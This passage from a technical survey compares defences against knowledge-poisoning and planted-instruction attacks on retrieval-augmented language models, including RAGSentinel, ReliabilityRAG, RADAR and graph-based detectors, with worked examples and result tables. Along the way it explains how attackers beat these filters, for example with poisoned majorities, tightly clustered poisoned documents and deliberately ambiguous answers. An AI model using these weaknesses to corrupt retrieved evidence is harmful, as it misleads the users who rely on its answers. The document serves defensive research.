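where $\sigma_d$ measures how spread out the scores are. The result lies between *R* and 2*R*. Of the documents within the cutoff, RAGSentinel passes on those with the lowest scores, up to half of the number retrieved.

The running example shows both outcomes if we use its embeddings in place of the hidden-state shifts and discard no dimensions. With one poisoned document among five benign ones, the poisoned document scores 1.94 and each benign document 0.77. The cutoff is 1.53, so RAGSentinel removes the poisoned document. With three poisoned documents, the poisoned ones score 0.17 and the benign ones 1.42, and RAGSentinel keeps all three poisoned documents and one benign one, as GRADA did. The benign documents are the majority,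 but they are widely spread, and the poisoned ones are so close together that the geometric median lies closer to them.

Real candidate sets were easier to defend than this in Quan and colleagues' tests, most of which had one poisoned document among ten. Across three collections and three language models, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded between 32% and 61% of the time without a defence, and between 3% and 11% with RAGSentinel. Averaged over the collections, the success rate against RAGSentinel was 6% with one poisoned document, 12% with two, 22% with three and 36% with four. The protection therefore weakens well before poisoned documents make up half the set.

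With Mistral-7B as the answering model, RAGSentinel flagged between 3% and 6% of benign documents under the same attack and missed between 5% and 10% of poisoned ones. The false positive rate counts only documents beyond the cutoff. But RAGSentinel keeps at most five of ten documents, so when one is poisoned, it also discards at least four of the nine benign ones.

Whether that lowers accuracy depends on the model and the collection. On clean questions from MS-MARCO, accuracy stayed at 82% with Mistral-7B but fell from 86% to 72% with Llama-3.1-8B.

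### What the certificate guarantees

Quan and colleagues describe their filter as certifiable. They present a theorem that, under certain conditions, the model receives exactly half of the retrieved documents (rounded up) and none of them is poisoned. The theorem does not guarantee that the filter keeps any particular benign document, or that the answer is correct, since the benign documents may be irrelevant or mistaken.

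Besides the assumptions described earlier (a poisoned minority, closely grouped benign remainders and a minimum distance between the two groups), the theorem requires the gap in scores between the groups to be larger than the amount by which RAGSentinel widens its cutoff. Another condition is

$$\|\mu_b\|>\frac{k}{k-2k'}\,\Delta_E$$

Here *k* is the number of retrieved documents, *k'* is the number of poisoned ones, $\mu_b$ is the average of the benign remainders, and $\Delta_E$ is the largest distance between any two of them. The right-hand side is the farthest the attacker can push the geometric median from the benign average. With ten documents, the multiplier on $\Delta_E$ rises from 1.25 when one is poisoned to 5 when four are.

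This condition is strict. The remainders add up to zero, so with one poisoned document among ten, the benign average is only a ninth as long as the poisoned remainder. To meet the condition, no two benign remainders can be farther apart than about 9% of the poisoned remainder's length. The nine benign documents must therefore affect the separate model in almost the same way, which seems unlikely for ten search results of mixed relevance. The eight-document example misses the condition by a factor of about ten.

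RAGSentinel worked on one of Quan and colleagues' own examples even though the example didn't meet the conditions of the theorem that guarantees success. The question asks at what age people can take money from an IRA, an American retirement account. Two poisoned passages say 45, but the correct age for withdrawals without a penalty is 59½. RAGSentinel removed both poisoned passages, and the model answered correctly. However, two benign pages that only listed common questions scored 1.95 and 1.92, farther from the consensus than one of the poisoned passages, which scored 1.84. Under the theorem's conditions, every benign document would be closer to the consensus than every poisoned one.

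The certificate gives conditions under which the method must succeed, but a defender can't check them during deployment because that would require knowing which documents are poisoned. The defender therefore can't use the certificate to determine whether a given answer is safe.

### Spectral and local Mahalanobis scores

GRADA reduces the graph to a total of support for each document. Spectral analysis looks for a division in the graph as a whole. A common version gives each document a number $x_i$ by minimising

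$$\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}(x_i-x_j)^2\qquad\text{with}\quad\sum_i x_i=0,\quad\sum_i x_i^2=1$$

A strong edge increases the penalty for giving two documents different numbers, so documents in the same group receive similar ones. The numbers that minimize the total penalty form an eigenvector of a matrix built from the edge weights. The minimum, called the Fiedler value, is small when the graph divides easily into two parts.

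In the eight-document example, spectral analysis gives each benign document a value of 0.27 and each poisoned document −0.46. With only one poisoned document, the values are 0.18 and −0.91. It therefore separates the two groups in both cases, including the one where GRADA ranked the poisoned documents first. But the signs are arbitrary, and the values don't show which group is the attacker's. A detector that flags the documents with the largest absolute values flags the smaller group, so it too depends on the attacker being in the minority.

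*TopoGuard* (2026) builds a new similarity graph for each question and applies this kind of analysis to it. It targets attacks that split their content between documents so that the documents are harmful only in combination.

Local Mahalanobis distance tests for individual outliers instead. The Mahalanobis detector described earlier compares each document with a fixed set of clean ones. The local version estimates the average and the directions of variation from the documents retrieved alongside each one, so it needs no clean set, but poisoned documents can distort the estimate. A tight group of them moves the average towards itself and can make its members look ordinary.

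The two scores do best against different attacks. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned document scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With Contriever as the retriever, spectral analysis did better against PoisonedRAG, with an AUROC of 0.80 on Natural Questions. Local Mahalanobis distance did better against PoisonCraft, with 0.88 on Natural Questions and 0.80 on HotpotQA.

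An AUROC of 0.80 means that a randomly chosen poisoned document and a randomly chosen benign one are ranked in the wrong order one time in five. In Kumar and Sahaym's test, perplexity reached an AUROC of about 0.77 but caught no poisoned passages at a strict threshold, so AUROC alone doesn't establish that a filter is usable. Spectral analysis did better against PoisonedRAG, reducing the attack's success while flagging few benign documents.

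## Using contradictions between documents

Contradiction-based filters identify the answer each document supports, then look for conflicts. The evidence comes from conflicts between poisoned and benign documents. For example, a poisoned document that names John Williams as the composer contradicts any benign document that names the real one.

### Similar texts with opposite meanings

Two texts can share nearly every word and still disagree. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with two long sentences about grants, identical except that one has "may be available" and the other "may very well be available". Their embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one sentence raises the similarity to 0.98, so the contradictory pair has more similar embeddings than the pair that agrees.

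*Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021) reports the same pattern in a small test. For every model tested, sentence pairs that differed by a negation or an antonym had a higher average similarity than pairs that experts rated as very close in meaning. A negated copy keeps most of the original's words, while an honest paraphrase may change many of them.

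To detect contradictions, *SparseCL* (2024) trains embeddings so that the difference between two contradictory texts is concentrated in a few dimensions. It then scores pairs of texts on both this concentration and their cosine similarity.

The main contradiction-based filters, ReliabilityRAG and RADAR, use a natural-language-inference (NLI) model, which takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "Lalo Schifrin wrote the theme" entails "The theme has a composer", contradicts "John Williams alone wrote the theme", and neither entails nor contradicts "The theme is famous".

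*Teaching a Language Model to Distinguish Between Similar Details* (2024) found that shared words and ideas could also lead an NLI model to miss a contradiction. Whole passages are also difficult because they contain many claims, and most NLI models are trained on pairs of sentences.

Both filters therefore have a language model read one document at a time, then compare its short answers, such as "Lalo Schifrin". (RobustRAG combines its separate answers by voting on keywords or on the next word.) If a document doesn't contain an answer, the model should reply "I don't know", and the filter drops the document. This could be a problem for questions that need facts from several documents, because none of those documents answers the question alone.

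Asking a model to watch for contradictions works less well. In *Cordon-MAS* (2026), giving the model all the documents and prompting it to check them against one another lowered the attack success rate only from 34% to 24%. The model also often refused to answer when good evidence was available.

### Keeping the largest consistent set

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, build a contradiction graph from the short answers. Two documents get an edge if the NLI model puts the probability of a contradiction at 0.5 or more. ReliabilityRAG then finds a maximum independent set, which is the largest set of documents with no edge between any two of them:

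$$S^\star=\arg\max_{S\subseteq V}|S|\qquad\text{with no edge inside } S$$

Here *V* is the set of documents that gave an answer. If several sets tie for largest, ReliabilityRAG compares their ranks in order and prefers higher-ranked documents, so it chooses documents 1, 2 and 3 over documents 1, 2 and 5. The language model then answers the question from the full text of the chosen documents.

ReliabilityRAG finds the set by checking every possible subset. Ten documents have 1,024 subsets and twenty have about a million, which a computer can check in milliseconds.

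Suppose the five benign documents in the running example all lead to "Lalo Schifrin" and the three poisoned ones to "John Williams". All 15 pairs of a benign and a poisoned document get an edge, and no other pair does. No independent set can mix the two groups, so the largest independent set consists of the five benign documents, and ReliabilityRAG removes only the three poisoned ones.

GRADA ranked the poisoned documents first in this example because they were so similar to one another. In a contradiction graph, that similarity gives them no advantage, because each document counts once.

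If the numbers are reversed, with five poisoned documents and three benign ones, ReliabilityRAG keeps all the poisoned documents and removes all the benign ones. With four of each, the choice depends on rank. The poisoned documents are closer to the question, so a retriever that ranks by similarity would put them first and ReliabilityRAG would keep them.

### Sampling from a longer list

Fifty documents have about a quadrillion subsets, too many to check, so for longer lists ReliabilityRAG draws 20 random samples of two documents each. The chance of drawing the document at rank *i* is proportional to $0.9^{\,i-1}$, and the same document can come up more than once. The language model answers the question from each sample, and ReliabilityRAG looks for the largest consistent set of samples rather than of documents.

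With these weights, the top document appears in about four of the 20 samples, while the document at rank 50 has a 2% chance of appearing in any of them. Shen and colleagues found that a single poisoned document ended up in the final selection for 61.4% of questions when it ranked first, 12.3% when it ranked 25th and 0.8% when it ranked last. Much of the protection against low-ranked poisoned documents therefore comes from rarely sampling them, and low-ranked benign documents are sampled just as rarely.

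The figure for the top rank is high partly because many search results don't answer the question. Once ReliabilityRAG drops them, the poisoned document has a larger share of the remaining weight.

### What the guarantee requires

ReliabilityRAG is guaranteed to keep exactly the benign documents if the NLI model makes no mistakes, all benign answers agree, every poisoned answer contradicts every benign one, and fewer than half of the documents are poisoned. Any consistent set that includes a poisoned document must then exclude all the benign ones, so it is smaller than the benign group.

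Shen and colleagues also prove a result for an imperfect NLI model. Let $\epsilon_1$ be the chance that it sees a contradiction between two benign answers, and $\epsilon_2$ the chance that it misses one between a benign and a poisoned answer. If *m* of the *k* documents are benign, the theorem requires at most a fifth of the documents to be poisoned and

$$\epsilon_1<\frac{\mu}{m},\qquad \epsilon_2<\frac{(1-\mu)m-1}{(1+\delta)\,e\,m}$$

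where *e* is about 2.718, μ is a constant between 0 and ½, and δ is one between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, the chance that a poisoned document enters the chosen set shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows.

With 20 documents, four of them poisoned, and μ = ¼, the NLI model can miss up to about a quarter of the real contradictions, but it must report false contradictions between benign answers less than 1.6% of the time. This limit is so low because every false contradiction can break up the benign majority, and it falls as the number of benign documents rises. The NLI model that Shen and colleagues use is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% accurate on a deliberately difficult one. Those tests don't measure $\epsilon_1$ or $\epsilon_2$ directly, but the results suggest that a rate below 1.6% is hard to achieve.

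The proof also assumes the errors are independent, which is doubtful when many documents give the same answer. If the NLI model misses the conflict between "Lalo Schifrin" and "John Williams" in one pair of documents, it will miss it in every pair with those answers.

In simulations with a 5% rate of false contradictions and a 20% or 40% rate of missed ones, poisoned documents rarely entered the largest set until they made up more than about three in ten documents or seven in 20. The simulations assumed that errors were independent.

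The guarantee for the sampling version depends on the poisoned documents' share of the total weight. If that share is 10%, roughly the weight of one top-ranked document, a sample of two documents is clean with probability 0.9² = 0.81. Shen and colleagues calculate that at least half of the 20 samples will then be clean with probability at least 97.9%.

But having half the samples clean is enough only if the NLI model is perfect. The theorem for imperfect models requires that at most a fifth of the samples be contaminated. Under that limit, the same formula gives an upper bound of 99.6% on the chance of failure, which is almost no guarantee.

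### How well ReliabilityRAG works

Shen and colleagues ran most of their tests on Google search results with one poisoned document per question. The table shows the results with GPT-4o-mini, ten documents and a planted instruction. The figures for Natural Questions are percentages of correct answers, and those for biographies are quality scores out of 100:

| Method | Natural Questions, no attack | Natural Questions, attack at rank 1 | Natural Questions, attack at rank 10 | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, attack at rank 1 | Biographies, attack at rank 10 |
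|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG barely reduced answer quality when there was no attack. Its advantage over RobustRAG was largest for biographies, probably because RobustRAG's keyword vote discards most of the information a long answer needs. Results were similar whether the attack used false claims or planted instructions.

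Another test raises doubts about how much of this improvement comes from detecting contradictions. Shen and colleagues randomly reversed the NLI model's verdicts on RealtimeQA, a set of news questions. With half the verdicts reversed, the graph was pure noise, but the small model Mistral-7B still answered 51% of questions correctly with a planted instruction at rank 10. It scored 12% with no defence and 60% with the normal graph. Much of the improvement apparently came from discarding some documents and preferring high-ranked ones.

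To test larger attacks, Shen and colleagues first replaced every irrelevant search result with a reworded copy of a relevant one. With the last four of ten documents poisoned, accuracy on RealtimeQA was about 52% with ReliabilityRAG and 26% with RobustRAG. Because of the replacement, all six benign documents had the right answer, whereas only 26% of the original search results for RealtimeQA and 31% for Natural Questions contained the correct answer word for word.

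ReliabilityRAG did much worse in other researchers' tests, which used more poisoned documents. In Jiao and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, it sometimes did worse than no defence when five of the ten documents were poisoned. Jin and colleagues tested it against plain planted instructions on Natural Questions, where about 95% of the documents retrieved without a defence were poisoned. ReliabilityRAG reduced the attack's success rate only from 95% to 85%, and half of the documents it passed to the model were still poisoned. It also reduced the share of untargeted questions with at least one relevant document from 52.2% to 45.8%.

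### RADAR's minimum cut

*RADAR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses the NLI model's probabilities directly instead of turning them into yes-or-no edges. For each pair of answers, it records an entailment score $M_{ij}$ and a contradiction score $C_{ij}$. Because one answer can entail another without the reverse being true, RADAR runs the NLI model in both directions and takes the geometric mean. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3, so two answers count as strongly agreeing only if each entails the other.

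RADAR also gives each document a centrality $v_i$, which is high if the document's answer agrees with the answers of other central documents. It scales these values from 0 for the least central document to 1 for the most central.

It then labels each document, with $y_i=1$ for keeping it and $y_i=0$ for removing it, and looks for the labels that minimise the energy

$$E(y)=\sum_i\big[y_iF_i+(1-y_i)S_i\big]+\sum_{i<j}M_{ij}\,|y_i-y_j|$$

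The cost of removing a document is $S_i=v_i\,e^{-i/k}$, where *i* is its rank, so removing a central, high-ranked document is expensive. The cost of keeping it is its average contradiction with the others, weighted by their centrality:

$$F_i=\frac{\sum_{j\neq i}C_{ij}v_j}{\sum_{j\neq i}v_j}$$

The last term of the energy adds a cost of $M_{ij}$ whenever RADAR keeps one of two agreeing documents and removes the other.

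RADAR finds the best labels by building a network from the documents and two extra nodes, a source and a sink. An edge of capacity $S_i$ runs from the source to each document $i$, an edge of capacity $F_i$ runs from that document to the sink, and edges of capacity $M_{ij}$ join the documents to one another. A cut divides the nodes into a source side and a sink side, and its capacity is the total capacity of the edges it severs. RADAR finds the cut with the smallest capacity and keeps the documents that fall on the source side.

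Removing a document cuts its source edge, which adds $S_i$ to the cut's total capacity, while keeping it cuts its sink edge, which adds $F_i$. Separating two documents adds $M_{ij}$. The total capacity of every cut therefore equals the energy of the corresponding labels, so the minimum cut gives the best labels. Standard algorithms can find this cut exactly and quickly as long as no capacity is negative. RADAR therefore includes contradictions through the sink edges, because an edge that favored separating two contradictory documents would need a negative capacity.

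After the cut, RADAR also drops any document whose answer has an average cosine similarity below 0.3 to the other answers it kept.

In the eight-document example, the benign documents have a centrality of 1 and the poisoned ones 0. Assume that the poisoned documents hold the top three ranks. These are the costs of four possible choices:

| Documents kept | Cost of keeping | Cost of removing | Total |
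|---|---|---|---|
| Benign only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| All eight | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Poisoned only | 3 | 2.40 | 5.40 |

RADAR keeps the five benign documents. With five poisoned documents and three benign ones, the centralities swap and RADAR keeps only the poisoned ones. It would drop the benign documents even if they held the top three ranks, because it multiplies their rank weight by a centrality of zero. The cut is the exact minimum of the energy in both cases, but that minimum keeps whichever group is larger.

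### Remembering the previous answer

Some questions have answers that change, such as who leads a country. For these, RADAR adds a memory node that represents the answer it gave last time. The node's source edge measures how likely the old answer is to be still correct:

$$S_{\text{old}}=\frac{\pi L}{\pi L+(1-\pi)(1-L)}$$

Here π is the old answer's average support among the previous documents, and *L* is its average support among the new ones. If both are 0.8, the result is 0.94. If support falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the result is 0.5. RADAR calculates the sink edge's weight in the same way, but from contradictions. It also connects the memory node to each new document with an edge weighted by their entailment score. The cut then determines whether RADAR keeps the old answer.

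Memory does not overcome a poisoned majority in the example. Suppose all the documents supported "Lalo Schifrin" last time, and five of the eight new ones are poisoned. The source edge of the memory node has its maximum capacity of 1. The cut that removes the old answer and the three benign documents has a capacity of 1, while every cut that keeps any of them has a capacity of at least 3. RADAR therefore discards the correct answer in memory.

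Chen and colleagues tested the memory node on 500 questions with search results from different years. About 78% of the questions had an answer that changed at least once. With no attack, memory raised accuracy from 54% to 74%. With a planted instruction at rank 1, memory raised accuracy from 48% to 64% but lowered the attack success rate only from 20% to 18%. Memory may not account for all of the improvement, because the version with memory also writes its final answer from the short answers instead of the documents.

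In the same test, ReliabilityRAG reached 54% accuracy with an attack success rate of 43% when it received the documents from all earlier years as well as the new ones.

### RADAR and ReliabilityRAG compared

Chen and colleagues also compared the filters on 100 RealtimeQA questions without memory, using a DeepSeek model and planted instructions. Each cell gives the accuracy followed by the attack success rate:

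| Documents and poisoned ranks | No defence | RobustRAG | ReliabilityRAG | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 documents, rank 1 | 25% / 74% | 64% / 7% | 69% / 15% | 69% / 11% |
| 10 documents, rank 10 | 59% / 28% | 69% / 4% | 74% / 6% | 75% / 5% |
| 50 documents, rank 1 | 35% / 65% | 69% / 9% | 67% / 18% | 72% / 5% |
| 50 documents, rank 50 | 60% / 23% | 71% / 4% | 76% / 3% | 76% / 3% |
| 50 documents, ranks 1 to 3 | 14% / 86% | 59% / 25% | 44% / 50% | 61% / 30% |

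RADAR's advantage over ReliabilityRAG is clearest with 50 documents and a poisoned document at the top, where RADAR reached 72% accuracy and 5% attack success, compared with 67% and 18% for ReliabilityRAG. With ten documents the two were nearly equal, so the gap probably comes mainly from how they read the larger set, rather than from RADAR's minimum cut. RADAR reads each of the 50 documents separately, while ReliabilityRAG samples them and often draws the top one.

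Sampling can also help. ReliabilityRAG reached 76% accuracy and 8% attack success on trivia questions from TriviaQA, compared with 70% and 16% for RADAR, when the document ranked 25th of 50 contained a planted instruction.

An attacker may need only a few poisoned documents. In the last row of the table, three out of 50 raised the attack success rate against RADAR from 5% to 30%. The comparison excludes documents without an answer, so when only two benign documents contain one, three poisoned documents are a majority.

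### Weakening the majority assumption

Honest sources can also produce the wrong majority. When Chen and colleagues asked who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, many pages described the winners unclearly, and the language model extracted only Maria Ressa's name from some of them. Those answers formed the largest group, so RADAR rejected the complete answer, which also names Dmitry Muratov. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that when a question has several defensible answers, ReliabilityRAG would favour the view of the highest-ranked documents.

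Rank is a useful sign of reliability if attackers struggle to rank highly. Shen and colleagues designed ReliabilityRAG for web search, where search companies have spent decades fighting manipulation. But when documents are ranked by similarity to the question, as in the standard PoisonedRAG test, preferring high-ranked documents can favour the attacker. For other collections, Shen and colleagues suggest signals such as citation counts or an author's seniority.

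Memory can preserve errors as well as correct answers. Another of Chen and colleagues' questions was who won football's World Cup, with club teams as the expected answers. For 2015, the search returned only one useful document, and RADAR gave the wrong answer when a poisoned document replaced it. For 2016, the only useful document was at rank 2. A poisoned document at rank 1 had higher centrality, so RADAR removed the correct document and the memory node preserved the outdated answer.

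A filter can also search for more evidence instead of choosing among the documents it already has. *ShieldRAG* (2026) collects an answer from each document, rewrites the question around each candidate answer and searches again, excluding the documents that the candidates came from. *Socrates-RAG* (2026) identifies a fact that would decide between the candidates and searches for a record of it. For the *Mission: Impossible* theme, that record might be the credits on the soundtrack album. If an attacker planted documents only for the original question, the new search may not return any of them, although the documents it does return can be poisoned too.

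All of these methods also need the poisoned answer to conflict visibly with the correct one, so an attacker may try an ambiguous answer such as "Schifrin or Williams".

### The cost of separate answers

Measurements of the delay from the extra model calls differ enormously:

| Test | Ordinary RAG or retrieval | ReliabilityRAG | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, 10 documents | 0.17 s | 0.61 s | – |
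| Shen and colleagues, 50 documents | 0.25 s | 1.32 s | – |
| Chen and colleagues, 10 documents | 2 s | 21 s | 21 s |
| Chen and colleagues, 50 documents | 2 s | 43 s | 87 s |
| Jin and colleagues | 8.4 s | 162.9 s | – |

Hardware and software probably explain much of the difference. Shen and colleagues used a data-centre processor and had a small model answer from many documents at once, while Jin and colleagues used a consumer graphics card. Even so, ReliabilityRAG took about four to 20 times as long as the ordinary system in every test.

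The graph calculations add almost nothing to RADAR's running time. With ten documents, RADAR spent 20 of its 21 seconds generating the separate answers, about a third of a second on the NLI model and less than a thousandth of a second on the cut. Shen and colleagues suggest using a smaller, faster model for the separate answers, but they warn that subtler attacks might get past it.

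## Combining a document's own features with its neighbours'

Most relational detectors ignore the clues that single-document detectors use. CleanBase scores a tight group of documents as equally suspicious whether its members are fluent or gibberish. RADAR does combine a penalty for each document with a penalty for each edge, but most of the document penalty also comes from comparing answers. A graph neural network can learn from labelled examples how to combine a document's own features with those of its neighbours.

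### One step of averaging

In each step, every node updates its features using its neighbours'. Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach (2026), in *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning*, describe a common type, the graph convolutional network, which takes a plain average:

$$h_i'=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(W\cdot\mathrm{mean}\{h_j: j\in N(i)\cup\{i\}\}\right)$$

Here $h_j$ is the list of features of document *j*, and $N(i)$ is the set of document *i*'s neighbours. The network learns the weights in the matrix *W*, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A final layer converts the result into a probability that the document is poisoned. A second step would bring in features from the neighbours' neighbours.

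Suppose each document in the eight-document example has one feature, a suspicion score from a single-document detector. The benign documents score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, and the poisoned ones score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. No threshold separates the two groups, because one benign document scores higher than one poisoned document. These are the scores after one averaging step, leaving out *W* and ReLU:

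| | Before averaging | No cross-class edges | All edges, equal weights | All edges, weighted by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign documents | 0.10 to 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.40 to 0.44 |
| Poisoned documents | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.54 to 0.55 |

With a similarity threshold of 0.5, the graph has no edges between documents of different classes. Each document gets the average of its own group, and any cutoff between 0.32 and 0.70 separates the groups perfectly. If the graph keeps all 28 edges with equal weights, every document gets the same average of all eight numbers, and the classifier can no longer tell them apart.

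Weighting the neighbours by similarity (and the document itself by 1) gives a result in between. The gap between the group averages shrinks from 0.38 to 0.12, but the scores within each group move so close together that a cutoff of 0.5 still works. Averaging therefore smooths out the single-document detector's errors but also pulls the two classes towards each other.

A short calculation shows when the benefit is larger. Suppose each document has *d* neighbours, a fraction *h* of which share its label. One averaging step multiplies the gap between the classes by

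$$\frac{1+(2h-1)d}{d+1}$$

If the scores within a class vary independently, their spread shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{d+1}$. With four neighbours, this gives:

| Neighbours with the same label | Gap between classes, relative to before | Gap divided by spread, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| 75% | 0.60 | 1.34 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 25% | −0.20 | −0.45 |
| 0% | −0.60 | −1.34 |

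Averaging helps only if more than about 65% of the neighbours share a document's label. The real benefit is probably smaller, since one attacker's documents are unlikely to have independent scores. In the last two rows, benign documents have higher averages than poisoned ones. A network trained on such graphs could learn that higher averages indicate benign documents, but it would then reverse the labels in graphs where most neighbours share a label.

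Both kinds of graph can occur in retrieval. The distances that Jiao and colleagues measured suggest that in a coordinated attack, a poisoned document's nearest neighbours are usually poisoned too. A lone poisoned document, however, has only benign neighbours. Edges between poisoned and clean documents can also easily arise by accident because, as Kim and colleagues point out, poisoned documents and relevant clean ones both lie close to the question.

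### Keeping a document's own features

A network can avoid some of this blurring by treating the document and its neighbours as separate inputs:

$$h_i'=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{self}}\,h_i+W_{\text{nb}}\cdot\mathrm{mean}\{h_j:j\in N(i)\}\right)$$

GraphSAGE, a widely used graph network, works roughly like this. In the example with all 28 edges, the step preserves each document's own score, and the network can learn to set $W_{\text{nb}}$ to zero when the neighbours are uninformative. It then does as well as the single-document detector, which still makes at least one error here.

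Another option is to measure how much a document differs from its neighbours, which suits cases where only one retrieved document is poisoned. For example, if a poisoned document with a score of 0.7 has edges to all five benign documents, its score is 0.38 above its neighbours' average, while the most suspicious benign document's score is only 0.26 above its own neighbours' average.

The difference measure fails when the three poisoned documents have edges only to one another. The one that scores 0.7 has neighbours averaging 0.7, so its difference is zero. The largest difference in the graph, 0.35, belongs to the benign document that scores 0.6. Averaging works well on this graph, but the difference measure works better when there is only one poisoned document. A network with separate weights could learn either rule, since setting $W_{\text{nb}}$ to the negative of $W_{\text{self}}$ gives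 a difference. Its training examples would need to include both kinds of attack.

### Neighbourhoods that are too uniform or too mixed

Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *NeighborDiv*, leave out the node's own features altogether. Their method, designed for graphs in general, looks at how similar a node's neighbours are to one another:

$$D_i=\mathrm{Var}\{\mathrm{sim}(p,q): p,q\in N(i)\}$$

It then scores the node by how far $D_i$ is from the median for the whole graph, in either direction. The method needs no training. A node with fewer than two neighbours gets a neutral score, so an isolated poisoned document would go undetected.

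In the eight-document example with every edge kept, $D_i$ is 0.033 for each benign document and 0.018 for each poisoned one. The median is 0.033, so only the poisoned documents differ from it. With five poisoned documents and three benign ones, the median would be a poisoned document's value and the benign documents would differ from it, so here too the method relies on a benign majority.

Wei and colleagues ran controlled tests on artificial graphs of 2,000 nodes in five communities, with about 15 neighbours per node. They varied the graphs' homophily, which is the share of edges that join nodes from the same community. They then rewired 50 nodes so that all their neighbours came from one community, or so that their neighbours came evenly from all five. For comparison, they also tested a residual score, which measures how far a node's features are from a weighted combination of its neighbours'.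 The table shows AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Rewired neighbourhoods and method | Homophily 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too uniform, NeighborDiv | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.978 | 0.933 | 0.799 |
| Too uniform, residual score | 0.752 | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.634 | 0.537 |
| Too mixed, NeighborDiv | 0.785 | 0.778 | 0.880 | 0.847 | 0.362 |
| Too mixed, residual score | 0.541 | 0.481 | 0.504 | 0.600 | 0.740 |

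NeighborDiv did better than the residual score in every setting except the one where 90% of edges joined nodes from the same community. In that setting, NeighborDiv ranked nodes with mixed neighbourhoods as less suspicious than normal ones, and the residual score did much better.

Part of the reason is that variance doesn't distinguish between mostly similar and mostly dissimilar neighbours. Suppose two neighbours have a similarity of 1 if they share a community and 0 otherwise. In an evenly mixed neighbourhood, 20% of pairs match and the variance is 0.16. In a normal neighbourhood at a homophily of 0.9, about 81% match, but the variance is 0.15. This can't be the whole explanation, because by the same arithmetic NeighborDiv should also do poorly at homophilies of 0.1 and 0.3, where it did reasonably well.

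The failure matters for retrieved text because a single poisoned document among benign ones that agree is close to the high-homophily case. How much a document differs from its neighbours is then likely to be more useful for detection than how much the neighbours differ from each other.

Wei and colleagues also tested four graph networks trained with labels on seven real graphs, none of them made of retrieved documents. When they trained each network on one graph and tested it on others, each network's average AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.50. NeighborDiv averaged 0.65, or 0.60 without a financial graph on which it did unusually well. These results probably understate how well trained networks would transfer between sets of retrieved documents. A detector for retrieved documents also faces a new graph for every question, but candidate sets from one system should resemble one another much more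 than a citation network resembles a graph of payments.

### When a plain classifier does better

Bissessur and colleagues studied a different kind of poisoning, in which an attacker changes some of the labels used to train a graph network. Their defence, CoLAT, looks for suspicious labels and deliberately changes them during training, which makes the network less sensitive to any single label.

Cora ML is a citation graph where 81% of edges join papers in the same class. When the stronger of two attacks poisoned 30% of the labels, choosing suspicious labels by their disagreement with neighbours raised accuracy by about 31 percentage points, compared with about 5 points when choosing them by the classifier's own errors.

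In the Actor graph, only 22% of edges join nodes with the same label. Bissessur and colleagues compared two ways of choosing labels on this graph, one based on the errors of a graph network and the other on those of a plain neural network that ignores the edges. The plain network led to higher accuracy in eight of nine settings.

This is weak evidence that graph networks do worse when neighbours usually differ in label. The plain network led by at most two percentage points and trailed by about one in the remaining setting. Accuracy on the five-class task stayed below 29%. The plain network also replaced only the part that chose the labels, and the final classifier was still a graph network. The result fits the averaging calculation but doesn't settle which design would work better on retrieved documents.

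### Trained detectors for retrieved text

Few researchers have applied graph networks to poisoned retrieval, and few, if any, have compared them directly with single-document classifiers on the same documents. The closest system is SecureCollaRAG, which Wang, He and colleagues (2026) present in *Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems*. It collects information from several sources and uses a graph network to score their credibility, updating the scores over time. It aims to tolerate some malicious sources and keep essential domain knowledge intact.

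That second aim may be hard to meet, because an honest specialist source and a lone attacker can both differ from all their neighbours. SecureCollaRAG also checks where documents come from, which a similarity graph doesn't record. Wang and colleagues report that SecureCollaRAG remained robust when the sources held different kinds of data, but that result doesn't show how much the graph network contributed.

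CEG-RAG learns from whole candidate sets without using a graph network. It starts with a reranker that reads the question and one passage together (Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues, 2026, *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals*). The reranker's last layer produces a summary vector for the pair, which serves as the passage's features (project page, *CEG RAG*).

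CEG-RAG then uses multiple-instance learning, in which training labels apply to groups. Each retrieved set is labelled as poisoned or clean, and the model must learn which passages are poisoned. In the simplest form, a set's score is the highest score of any passage in it. To separate poisoned sets from clean ones, the model must learn to give high scores to the kinds of passages that appear only in poisoned sets. Once CEG-RAG detects poisoning, it replaces the suspicious passages so that the answering model still receives the usual amount of text.

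In tests on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, CEG-RAG detected more than 85% of poisoned sets and located more than 88.4% of suspicious passages, with few false alarms. It reduced the attack success rate by 88.74% on average. These results show that labels for whole sets can be enough to train a detector. This is useful because a developer may know that an answer was wrong without knowing which passage caused it. The results don't show that comparing passages helps. The reranker reads each passage separately, so if a set's score depended only on its most suspicious passage, CEG-RAG would be a single-document detector trained with less precise labels.

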